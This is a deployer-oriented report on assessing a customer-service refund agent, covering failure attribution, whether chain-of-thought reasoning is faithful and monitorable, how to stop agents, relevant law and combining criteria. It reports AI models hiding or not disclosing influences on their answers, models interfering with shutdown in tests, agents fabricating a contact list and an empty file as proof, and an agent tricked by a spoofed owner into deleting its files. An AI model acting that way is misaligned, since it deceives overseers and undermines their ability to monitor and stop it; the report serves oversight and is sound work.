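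| Deng and colleagues, 300 runs from Who&When Pro, best model | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Much of the large improvement in the last row comes from using a different benchmark. *Who&When Pro* creates its failures by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then inserting an error, so the cause is known. Even the simple method of showing a model the whole log at once found the exact step 69.7% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 17.9% for the same model on the original Who&When.

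Real failures may not have a single cause. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a team from Adobe and the Korean university KAIST had three experts independently label 289 runs. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which step failed. The team argues that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability by marking reasonable answers wrong.

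That criticism of the scores is fair, but it doesn't help a deployer who needs to know what to fix. Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on 50 telecoms runs with real complaints and sometimes several causes. It found at least one true cause in 47% of runs, but on average only about a fifth of the steps it named were causes. More capable models were not clearly better. These tools can suggest where to look, but their output alone is not enough evidence to blame a supplier or an employee.

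Part of the disagreement is about what "cause" means. Suppose the courier sends a wrong record, the agent relies on it, and an approver whose job is to catch such errors approves the refund. Chen and colleagues would place the failure at the approval, because the mistake could still be corrected until then. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is the courier's wrong record. A deployer should choose its rule for identifying the cause before an incident, when nobody yet knows who will benefit from it.

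### Whether stated reasons are true

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it matches what led the model to its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
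|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification afterwards | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter the text and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

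Most of the evidence comes from tests that plant hints and check whether the model mentions using them. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for DeepSeek-R1, 95.5% in its reasoning and 72.5% in the answer shown to the user. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because the newer figures rely on keyword matching and *Lie to Me* warns that the rates depend on how researchers classify the text.

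Two of its other findings matter for customer service. Most of the models it tested acknowledged hints far less in their answers than in their reasoning, and customers see only the answers. Models were also less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules, so an agent that gives in to an angry customer may not mention the anger as a reason.

Some influences on a model's answer can be detected before it writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used readings of a model's internal state, taken before its reasoning began, to predict whether it would use a hint. These predictions were as accurate as those of a monitor that read the full reasoning. This makes the written reasoning a doubtful guide to what caused the answer, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

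*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. This is encouraging for hard problems, but a capable model can probably decide most refund requests without writing much down, so its reasoning in those cases may be less faithful.

Evidence on the newest models is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting misconduct. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's more powerful models have been improving on the company's own measure of unfaithful reasoning. No leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, so deployers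 cannot properly compare their models.

A model's stated reason for rejecting an option can be false, even when the reason is simple. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

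Rastogi then supplied facts that really were missing and asked again. In one of three versions of the experiment, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference could have been due to chance. The models were much weaker than those most deployers would use, but the method is useful for any agent. Staff can check a stated reason against the log, then change the fact it depends on and see whether the decision changes.

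False reasons can also waste an investigator's time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but misclassifies it as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning includes "no obstacles ahead", engineers may look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

### Which demand can be firm

Deployers can already make reconstruction a firm requirement, because it needs only ordinary software and an outsider can test it. For attribution, they can require an investigation with a named person in charge and a way to replay the run, but they can't require it to find a single cause every time. They can't yet require a true account of what drove the model's decision, because no available test can confirm one.

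A company can give customers an honest reason for a decision even without knowing what went on inside the model. For example, if the reason is "The courier delivered your parcel on 3 March", an employee can check it against the courier's record, and the company can change the decision if it is false.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes a similar approach. It builds explanations from the record of a run, and people then check a sample of them against that record. This check shows whether an explanation fits what the agent did, but it doesn't establish why the model did it.

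### What the law asks for

EU and UK law also focuses on records and understandable decisions.

| Law | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 for most uses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems that help decide about people | Telling people about the system and, if the decision seriously affects them, explaining its role and the main elements of the decision on request | In practice, from 2 December 2027 |
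| EU AI Act, systems that interact with people | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | For fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, meaningful information about the logic and, in most cases, a way to contest the decision and have a person review it | Since 25 May 2018 |
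| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | For similar decisions, information about the decision, a chance to respond, and human review | Since 5 February 2026 |

The AI Act's right to an explanation is formally separate from the duties that the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define those systems, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

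In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that "meaningful information" requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A complicated formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result.

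A deployer can often find out whether a fact affected a decision by replaying the decision with that fact changed. On a plain reading, none of these laws requires a company to describe what happened inside a model.

Refusing a £40 refund probably isn't significant enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But the Austrian case began with a small monthly bill, so retailers should not assume that the rules never apply to small sums.

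Data protection law also limits how long a company can keep personal data, including data in logs. The retailer decides to keep full logs for a year and a short record of each decision for six years, because customers in England and Wales generally have six years to sue over a contract.

### Is good behaviour enough?

One could reasonably argue for putting the effort into testing instead. The refund agent's 1,200 clean tests are better evidence of how it will handle next week's refunds than an explanation of any single decision. People are often poor at explaining their own choices too, and companies still employ them. A convincing explanation might even make a bad agent look trustworthy.

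GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for this view. OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, even though its reasoning is harder to monitor. Most of the evidence that it could evade monitoring comes from tests that instructed it to do so. A deployer that chose GPT-5.6 Sol because its reasoning is easier to monitor might therefore get an agent that is more likely to violate restrictions.

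A failure rate cannot settle an individual dispute. If the agent wrongs one customer in 400, that customer still needs someone to look at their case. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal could compare a screenshot of the chat with the airline's written policy, so it didn't need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong advice.

A log also lets the deployer search for other customers affected by the same fault. Good test results are a strong reason not to require knowledge of the model's inner reasons, but they can't replace a record of what the agent did.

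### The refund agent's log

The retailer stores the log in a separate system. To test the log, it gives 20 cases to a finance employee who did not help build the agent, with 15 minutes for each. Half the cases come from orders that staff placed in the live system. To pass, the employee must correctly state for all 20 cases what the customer asked, what the agent looked up and found, what it did, and which version was running.

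The employee can explain only 13 of the 20 actions. For the other seven, the log entry is "tracking: OK", which means only that the courier's service responded, not that the parcel arrived. The retailer starts recording the full result of every tool call. This doesn't change the model's inputs, so the earlier safety results still hold.

The employee gets all 20 new cases right. With so few cases, as many as 14% of all runs could still be impossible to reconstruct, so the retailer will repeat the test every month. The assessor also tries to edit and delete log entries, first with the agent's credentials and then with a developer's, and the system blocks every attempt.

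### One disputed refund, from log to answer

The retailer then rehearses a dispute by rerunning one of the six edge cases that the agent got wrong in the safety tests, this time with the improved log. In this case, a customer ordered a rug and a £38 lamp, which the retailer sent in separate parcels, and the lamp never arrived. The agent again refuses a refund, and an employee playing the customer complains.

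| Time | Log entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Email received: the lamp has not arrived | The customer's claim was clear |
| 09:14:05 | Order database returns parcel A (rug) and parcel B (lamp) | The agent had the right information |
| 09:14:07 | Agent requests tracking for parcel A; courier returns "delivered 3 March" | It checked the wrong parcel |
| 09:14:12 | Agent sends a refusal, saying that the courier delivered the parcel; no refund requested | The customer received a false reason |

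To find the cause, staff replay the email ten times in the copy of the retailer's systems. The agent refuses the refund eight times. When they change the database's output to list the lamp's parcel first, the agent checks the right parcel and grants the refund all ten times. The information from the database and the courier was accurate, so the fault is the agent's tendency to check only the first parcel listed.

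The staff also test the agent's stated reason by restoring the original order and changing parcel A's status to "lost". The agent now grants the refund every time. The tracking record therefore probably did drive the refusal, which means the stated reason was faithful, although it was about the rug.

An employee looks up parcel B, finds that the courier lost it, and writes to the customer: "We checked the tracking record for your rug instead of your lamp. The courier lost the lamp, so we are refunding £38." The employee can support each statement with a record, without relying on the agent's own explanation of what it did.

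Correcting the agent's instructions now would void its safety results, so the retailer saves the fix for the next monthly release. From now on, ordinary code will add a line to every refusal telling the customer how to get an employee to review it. The agent passes the explainability check, and the retailer adds the fault with split orders to the list of known problems.

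## Proving that the agent can be stopped

Staff can use the refund agent's log to find out why a payment was wrong, but to prevent the next wrong payment they have to halt the agent in time and leave it in a safe state. The head of support has shown that they can disable the agent's account, but nobody has measured how long refunds keep going out after a fault begins.

### What a stop has to reach

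Switching off the agent's software is only part of a stop, because its work can continue elsewhere.

| What has to stop | How it can keep going | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | Many hosting platforms automatically restart a program that has stopped | A setting that keeps it off until a person restarts it |
| Credentials | A connected system may rely on a permission it checked earlier | Revocation that takes effect in every system the agent uses |
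| Queued actions | The payment system may still send refunds it has already accepted | A way to hold the queue |
| Sub-agents | They may run on other servers with their own tokens | A list of them, and one command that stops them all |
| Work already passed on | The bank has the payment, or the customer has the email | A way to correct it, because no stop can recall it |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's software, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. None is enough alone. If the vendor stops the model, the agent's software may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the logs, and it does not reverse payments already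 sent.

Different companies usually control the places where an agent can be stopped. A retailer that rents its model can cut the tool connections and perhaps shut down the agent's server. Both are good places to stop the agent, because a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Closing the agent's account at the payment system, for example, works whatever the model outputs.

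A deployer with several agents also has to cut the communication channels between them. According to Perez, the agents in OpenAI's July incident communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change.

### Four ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it does | When to use it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Prevents new steps but keeps the agent's memory and its place in each task | Staff suspect a fault and need to check | No payment leaves, and every unfinished case is on a list |
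| Revoke access | Makes connected systems refuse the agent | Someone may have stolen its credentials, or the pause has failed | Every system refuses it, and no record is half-changed |
| Isolate | Cuts its network connections but leaves it running | Staff suspect an attack and want to investigate | The agent can reach nothing, and its memory and logs are intact |
| Full shutdown | Ends the process and revokes all access | Staff have confirmed a serious fault, or the agent is retiring | The logs are safe, people have taken over the work, and nothing can restart the agent automatically |

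A pause is the easiest stop to reverse, so staff are more likely to use it when they are unsure. It is also the weakest, especially if it relies on the agent's own software, which may be causing the problem. Staff need to be able to revoke access without waiting to see whether the pause works.

A halted system can still be dangerous. In July 2013, a fire broke out on a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

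The refund agent could leave a much smaller mess. If it stops after paying a customer but before recording the payment, an employee may pay the same customer again. Chemical plants avoid similar problems by shutting down in a written order, and a deployer can do the same:

1. Hold new requests.
2. Hold queued payments and messages.
3. Finish or cancel the current step, and record which.
4. Revoke the agent's access.
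5. End the process and save the logs.

In an emergency, staff may have to revoke access first and sort out the unfinished cases later.

Many plants also move to a safe state automatically if they lose power or a control signal. A payment system could work the same way by paying refunds only while it receives a regular "continue" signal from software outside the agent, so refunds would stop if that software failed.

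### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

Perez, a law professor, argues that a stop button is useless unless an organisation has also settled who will press it and when. His framework asks four questions:

- What can people stop, and how?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence justifies a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts?

The table above shows what people can stop. Deciding who may stop it is harder, because the person who notices a fault often isn't allowed to act. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one. Pausing an agent that answers emails is much safer than shutting down a refinery, so everyone on shift should be able to do it without asking permission. The owner can decide when to restart the agent.

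People with the authority to stop something may not use it. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Trained professionals hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

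It helps to decide in advance what evidence is enough to pause the agent. At a DuPont chemical plant in 2014, staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with the pipes. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which leaked and killed four workers. An employee who has to diagnose a fault before pausing the agent could make the same mistake. With a fixed threshold, such as a certain number of refunds in a row, the employee can pause the agent before diagnosing the fault.

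Support staff see the complaints, finance staff see the payments, and developers understand the software, so each may hold part of the evidence of a problem. Any of them should be able to raise the alarm. The agent's own report that everything is fine should not count as evidence.

The system must also check who is giving a stop command. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Stop commands should go through a separate control that requires a login, not through the inbox the agent reads.

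### How often anyone stops harmful AI

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He developed his classification rules on 80 of its 1,480 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements using a procedure he had fixed in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

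No person or mechanism stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. A built-in technical cutoff stopped it in only 32 of the other 241. Companies, regulators, courts, and platform or cloud providers stopped it in the rest.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop occurred, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something it required was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

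That reversal is a reason to test whether an agent can be stopped rather than just assign someone to stop it. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents like the retailer's.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that four out of five faults in deployed AI go unstopped. The database contains mostly things that went wrong, and a fault that somebody stopped quietly may never reach it. The definition of a stop was also strict, and excluded withdrawing a system after the harm was complete.

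Using language models made it practical to classify every incident twice, but they often disagreed.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Agreement adjusted for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

The adjusted scores are low partly because most incidents fell into one category, which makes chance agreement high. But agreement between two models does not show that they are right. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five.

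The finding that most incidents involved no stop is fairly robust, since the share rose to about 86% when Perez resolved the contested cases the other way. His explanation of what was missing is less certain. He has no measure of agreement on whether a gap was legal or technical, and his rules counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps even though there is also no reliable technology to screen them in advance.

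### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Most of the seven concern suspending a service or its use. Three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. He did not cover every country and left out laws for particular fields, such as road vehicles, so a deployer in a regulated industry may have other duties.

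Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system they have reason to consider a risk. As Perez points out, the Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. These duties, like the Act's other postponed duties for high-risk systems, probably won't cover the refund agent. Article 14 is still a useful starting point for a contract if the deployer adds a maximum time to stop and a description of the safe state.

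The US Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to:

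- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down completely

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Under Lieu's published draft, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could appeal, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered OpenAI's July incident, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

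The retailer is far too small for the bill to cover, but an order against its vendor could stop its agent with little warning. Even without the bill, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access did not fully return until 1 July. Lieu argues that the episode shows the need for graduated options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. Deployers also need a plan for working without the model for weeks.

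### What each minute costs

Because the time to stop runs from the start of the fault, it includes the time people take to notice the fault and decide what to do. A simple formula turns that time into money:

- loss before a halt = value per action × actions per hour × time to stop in hours

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to stop the refund agent. With refunds of £200 and the cap of 30 an hour, the loss is £200 × 30 × ⅓ = £2,000. Without the cap, an agent that paid one refund a second would lose £200 × 3,600 × ⅓ = £240,000 in the same time.

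The formula can also set the maximum time to stop:

- maximum time to stop in hours = tolerable loss ÷ (value per action × actions per hour)

The retailer's finance director will tolerate a loss of £3,000 from one fault. A fault that loses £6,000 an hour would reach that limit in 30 minutes. If the agent issued one £200 refund a second, it would reach the limit in 15 seconds, so only an automatic stop could be fast enough.

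The calculation counts only money, but an email that reveals a customer's address does harm that a refund cannot undo. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault. An agent that wrongly paid £50 once an hour from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would lose £3,150, more than the fast fault cost in the 20 minutes before staff stopped it. The agent's ordinary decisions therefore need regular checks even if staff can stop it quickly.

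### Stopping when nothing is wrong

An alarm that goes off sooner reduces the loss from real faults but also causes more unnecessary stops. The retailer considers an alarm that goes off after several emails in a row lead to a refund. Normally about 30% do. If the emails are independent of one another, the number of false alarms a day after a run of k refunds is roughly:

- 400 × 0.7 × 0.3ᵏ

The 0.7 is there because each new run has to follow an email that did not lead to a refund.

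| Refunds in a row | Time to alarm at 30 refunds an hour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | About two every three days |
| 7 | 14 minutes | About one every 16 days |
| 10 | 20 minutes | About one every 20 months |

The retailer chooses a threshold of seven because ten would use up most of the 30 minutes before anyone knew there was a problem, and five would set off the alarm so often that staff might start to ignore it. There will probably be more false alarms than the formula predicts, because real emails are not fully independent. For example, a courier's bad week could produce a run of valid claims.

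An unnecessary pause causes fairly little disruption. During a two-hour pause, about 33 emails would arrive, and employees could answer them in under three hours of work at five minutes each. A full shutdown interrupts more and takes longer to reverse, so it should require stronger evidence.

Some stops are malicious. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Someone could similarly trigger the retailer's alarm by sending a burst of valid-looking claims. The log should record who or what caused each stop, so that staff can spot abuse. But nobody should be punished for an honest mistake, because that would make others hesitate to stop the agent.

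### Falling back to people

Once the agent stops, employees have to take over its work. They need access that does not depend on the agent's account, a written returns policy they can follow without the agent, and enough time. Answering 400 emails a day by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 33 hours, or roughly five people's full-time work.

Few companies will keep five spare employees for an agent that rarely stops. The retailer plans to send an automatic reply about the delay, deal first with customers who are owed money, and borrow staff from other teams if the stop lasts more than a day. Once a month, it also has employees answer a morning's emails without the agent so they don't forget how to handle refunds.

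The kill switch bill's possible measures include moving to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That could keep the service running, but only if the deployer has tested the backup before the emergency.

### When to restart

Aviation has a good rule, which is to stop quickly and restart only after proof that the danger is gone. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for a return. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

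Without such conditions, the pressure of a growing inbox will probably decide when the agent restarts. The retailer requires all of the following:

- Staff have reviewed every action since the fault began and corrected what they can.
- They have found the cause, or added a limit that blocks the same failure.
- The changed version has passed every test that the change made out of date.
- The agent has new credentials if anyone might have stolen the old ones.
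- The owner has approved the restart, and someone who did not work on the fix has agreed.

The second condition covers faults whose cause nobody can establish. After a false alarm, staff only need to review the agent's actions, and the owner can restart it at once. After a real fault, an employee approves every refund for the first day.

### The refund agent's drill

The retailer tests the stop in its live system, using 40 orders that staff have placed. The assessor chooses an evening and tells only the finance director. Customers' emails wait in the inbox while the drill runs. The assessor makes the tracking service wrongly report every staff parcel as lost, then sends the agent a claim every two minutes. The retailer passes only if the last wrong refund goes out within 30 minutes and every unfinished case appears on a list for employees.

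The first drill takes 55 minutes. The alarm works, but the employee on shift isn't allowed to pause the agent and spends 17 minutes trying to reach the head of support, who then disables the agent's account. Two refunds had timed out earlier, and the payment system keeps retrying them until the last one goes through. The assessor also tries a full shutdown, but the hosting platform restarts the agent two minutes later.

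At £6,000 an hour, a 55-minute fault could cost £5,500, so the agent fails. The retailer turns off the automatic restart and gives everyone on shift a pause button that also holds queued refunds and retries. If nobody is on shift, the alarm pauses the agent automatically. None of this affects the safety results.

The assessor repeats the drill two weeks later with a different shift.

| Time since the fault began | First drill | Repeat drill |
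|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Someone stops the agent | 31 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Last wrong refund leaves | 55 minutes | 20 minutes |

In the repeat drill, the last refund was already on its way to the bank when the employee pressed the button. The pause held up another refund that the agent had already promised to a member of staff. That case appeared on the list of unfinished work, and an employee resolved it. The full shutdown worked this time, and the agent stayed off until the head of support restarted it.

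The agent passes with a time to stop of 20 minutes. The loss would be £2,000 if every refund were for £200 and approvers accepted them all, or £500 if the agent made only £50 refunds, the largest that need no approval. Another shift might take longer to stop the agent, so the retailer will repeat the drill every three months and after any change to the payment system.

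## Combining the criteria into a decision

The refund agent has passed all six criteria, each at the second attempt. The retailer now has to turn these results into one decision. A poor rule for combining them would have led it to approve the agent too early.

To compare the rules, the retailer scores each criterion from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means there is no evidence that the control works, 1 or 2 means it works only partly, 3 is a pass with a known weakness, and 4 is a pass with no known weakness.

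| Criterion | Before the first shutdown drill | Now | Reason for the current score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | 4 | Staff can trace every test refund to the agent |
| Ownership | 4 | 4 | The owner withdrew the agent without help |
| Boundaries | 3 | 3 | Every limit held, but none caps the loss over a whole day |
| Safety | 3 | 3 | Six prompt injections worked, and the agent mishandles split orders |
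| Explainability | 4 | 4 | An outsider reconstructed all 20 cases |
| Shutdown control | 0 | 3 | Staff stopped the agent in 20 minutes, but only one shift has done it |
| Total | 18 of 24 (75%) | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | |

### Four rules for combining the results

A weighted total multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. With equal weights, the refund agent scored 75% before its first drill. That clears a 70% pass mark, although nobody had shown that staff could stop the agent. In the drill, wrong refunds kept going out for 55 minutes.

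A higher pass mark doesn't solve the problem. An agent with five perfect scores and one 0 gets 83%, so only a pass mark above 83% would exclude every agent with a 0. That pass mark would also exclude an agent that scored 3 on everything, even though it has no failed control. Doubling the weight on shutdown would have reduced the refund agent's score to a failing 64%, but an agent with a 0 on shutdown and perfect scores on the other five criteria would still have passed with 71%.

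Another rule is to judge an agent by its lowest score. The refund agent would have failed with a 0 and would now get a 3. The rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it ignores the other five results. An agent with one 3 and five 4s gets the same score as an agent with six 3s, so the rule is little help in choosing between them.

A third rule uses gates, which are criteria an agent must pass to be deployed, whatever its other results. The deployer checks the gates first and calculates a total only for agents that pass them all, perhaps to decide which one to buy. All six criteria should be gates for an agent that pays customers, but explainability might not need to be one for an agent that summarises internal meetings.

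Gates can still let through an agent that only narrowly passes each one. Suppose staff need 29 minutes to stop the agent, approvers catch only 16 of 20 planted errors, and the agent takes nearly one harmful action a day. It passes every gate, but nobody has assessed whether the combination is tolerable.

The fourth rule, a written argument, asks that question directly. Engineers call it a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The retailer might start with the claim that no single fault will cost it more than £3,000. That depends on three smaller claims:

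- The payment system limits how fast the agent can pay, which the boundary tests support.
- Staff can stop the agent within 30 minutes of a fault, which the drill supports.
- Somebody will notice the fault, which depends on the alarm.

The third claim is weak because the alarm goes off only after seven refunds in a row. A fault that mixes wrong refunds with correct refusals might never trigger it, and this gap does not show in any of the six scores.

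A safety case takes longer to prepare than a score, and a persuasive author can hide gaps in it. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years. Someone other than the author should therefore try to refute the safety case.

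Most deployers would probably do best to apply gates first and then write a page or two of argument about the remaining risk. They can leave out the total unless they are comparing several agents.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Many organisations would instead rate the remaining risk with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can rank risks in the wrong order.

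Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1. The matrix rates a risk "low" if both are below 0.5, "medium" if only one is above 0.5, and "high" if both are above 0.5.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

Risk A does more harm on average, but the matrix puts B first. Cox found that when severe harms are rare and minor ones are common, matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This pattern is common. For example, a refund agent will probably make many small mistakes for every serious leak of customer data. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

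Defenders of matrices have mostly tried to repair them. Levine (2012) recommended scales on which each category is ten times the one before, so that the ratings follow the product of likelihood and severity more closely. Duijm (2015) accepted many of the criticisms and offered rules for designing better matrices, along with a diagram with continuous scales. These changes reduce ranking errors, but on a tenfold scale two risks in the same cell could still differ by a factor of up to 100.

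Another defence is practical, since people often have no figures and still have to sort their risks. That is reasonable for a first sorting, such as putting the refund agent's actions into tiers. But by the final decision, the retailer knows the agent's failure rates, its payment limits and how long it takes to stop, so it can estimate losses in pounds.

The 0-to-4 scores have a similar flaw. Moving from 0 to 1 on shutdown adds as much to the total as moving from 3 to 4 on identity, but there is no reason to think the two improvements are worth the same.

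### How the criteria depend on one another

Adding up scores also treats the criteria as independent, but a failure in one can undermine the evidence for another. Reid and colleagues describe identity and logging as "foundational" controls because other controls rely on them.

| If this fails | What else becomes doubtful | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Explainability and shutdown | The log may name the wrong actor, and the agent may keep working under another login |
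| Ownership | Shutdown | Nobody has clear authority to decide when the agent restarts |
| Boundaries | Safety and shutdown | A harmful action could cost more than the tests assumed, and so could each minute of a fault |
| Safety | Ownership and approvals | Approvers face more bad requests than they can catch |
| Explainability | Safety | Nobody can tell whether a bad payment was a one-off or part of a pattern |
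| Shutdown control | Boundaries | A limit on refunds per hour does not limit the total loss if the fault never ends |

The shared login in the retailer's backup script was a failure of this kind. It counted against the identity criterion, but if the agent had used it, the log would have listed the agent's refunds under "support", and disabling the agent's account would not have stopped the refunds.

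A test of one criterion can also reveal a fault in another. While checking explainability, staff found that the agent looks up only the first parcel in a split order. A customer whose rug is lost in the first parcel could therefore claim for a lamp that arrived safely in the second, and the agent might pay. The retailer has to treat the fault as a safety problem as well as a cause of complaints.

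Several controls may also rely on the same software. The retailer's payment system enforces the £200 limit, the hourly cap, the approval step and the hold on queued refunds, so one bad update could disable all four. The retailer should not treat them as independent protections, and it should repeat the boundary tests and the drill after every update to that system.

### Why approving each agent does not approve the group

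Dependence becomes harder to manage when several agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

One reason is that agents' goals can conflict. In an example from IMDA, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each does its own job correctly, but the first could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks.

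Agents can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a retailer adds a second agent to check the first, and each wrongly accepts 5% of dishonest claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 0.25% of those claims. If the second agent misses half the claims the first misses, both accept 2.5%, ten times as many. Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

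False information can spread between agents too. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. Asked to look it up, a Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Testing each agent alone would probably not have predicted this.

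The group therefore needs its own assessment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with a few agents and a small action space, then adding more as the evidence improves. Testers should also deliberately cause faults, for example by taking one agent offline or corrupting the information it passes on, and see whether the other agents contain the fault or make it worse. If the group passes, the approval should cover only that combination of agents and should be reviewed if another is added.

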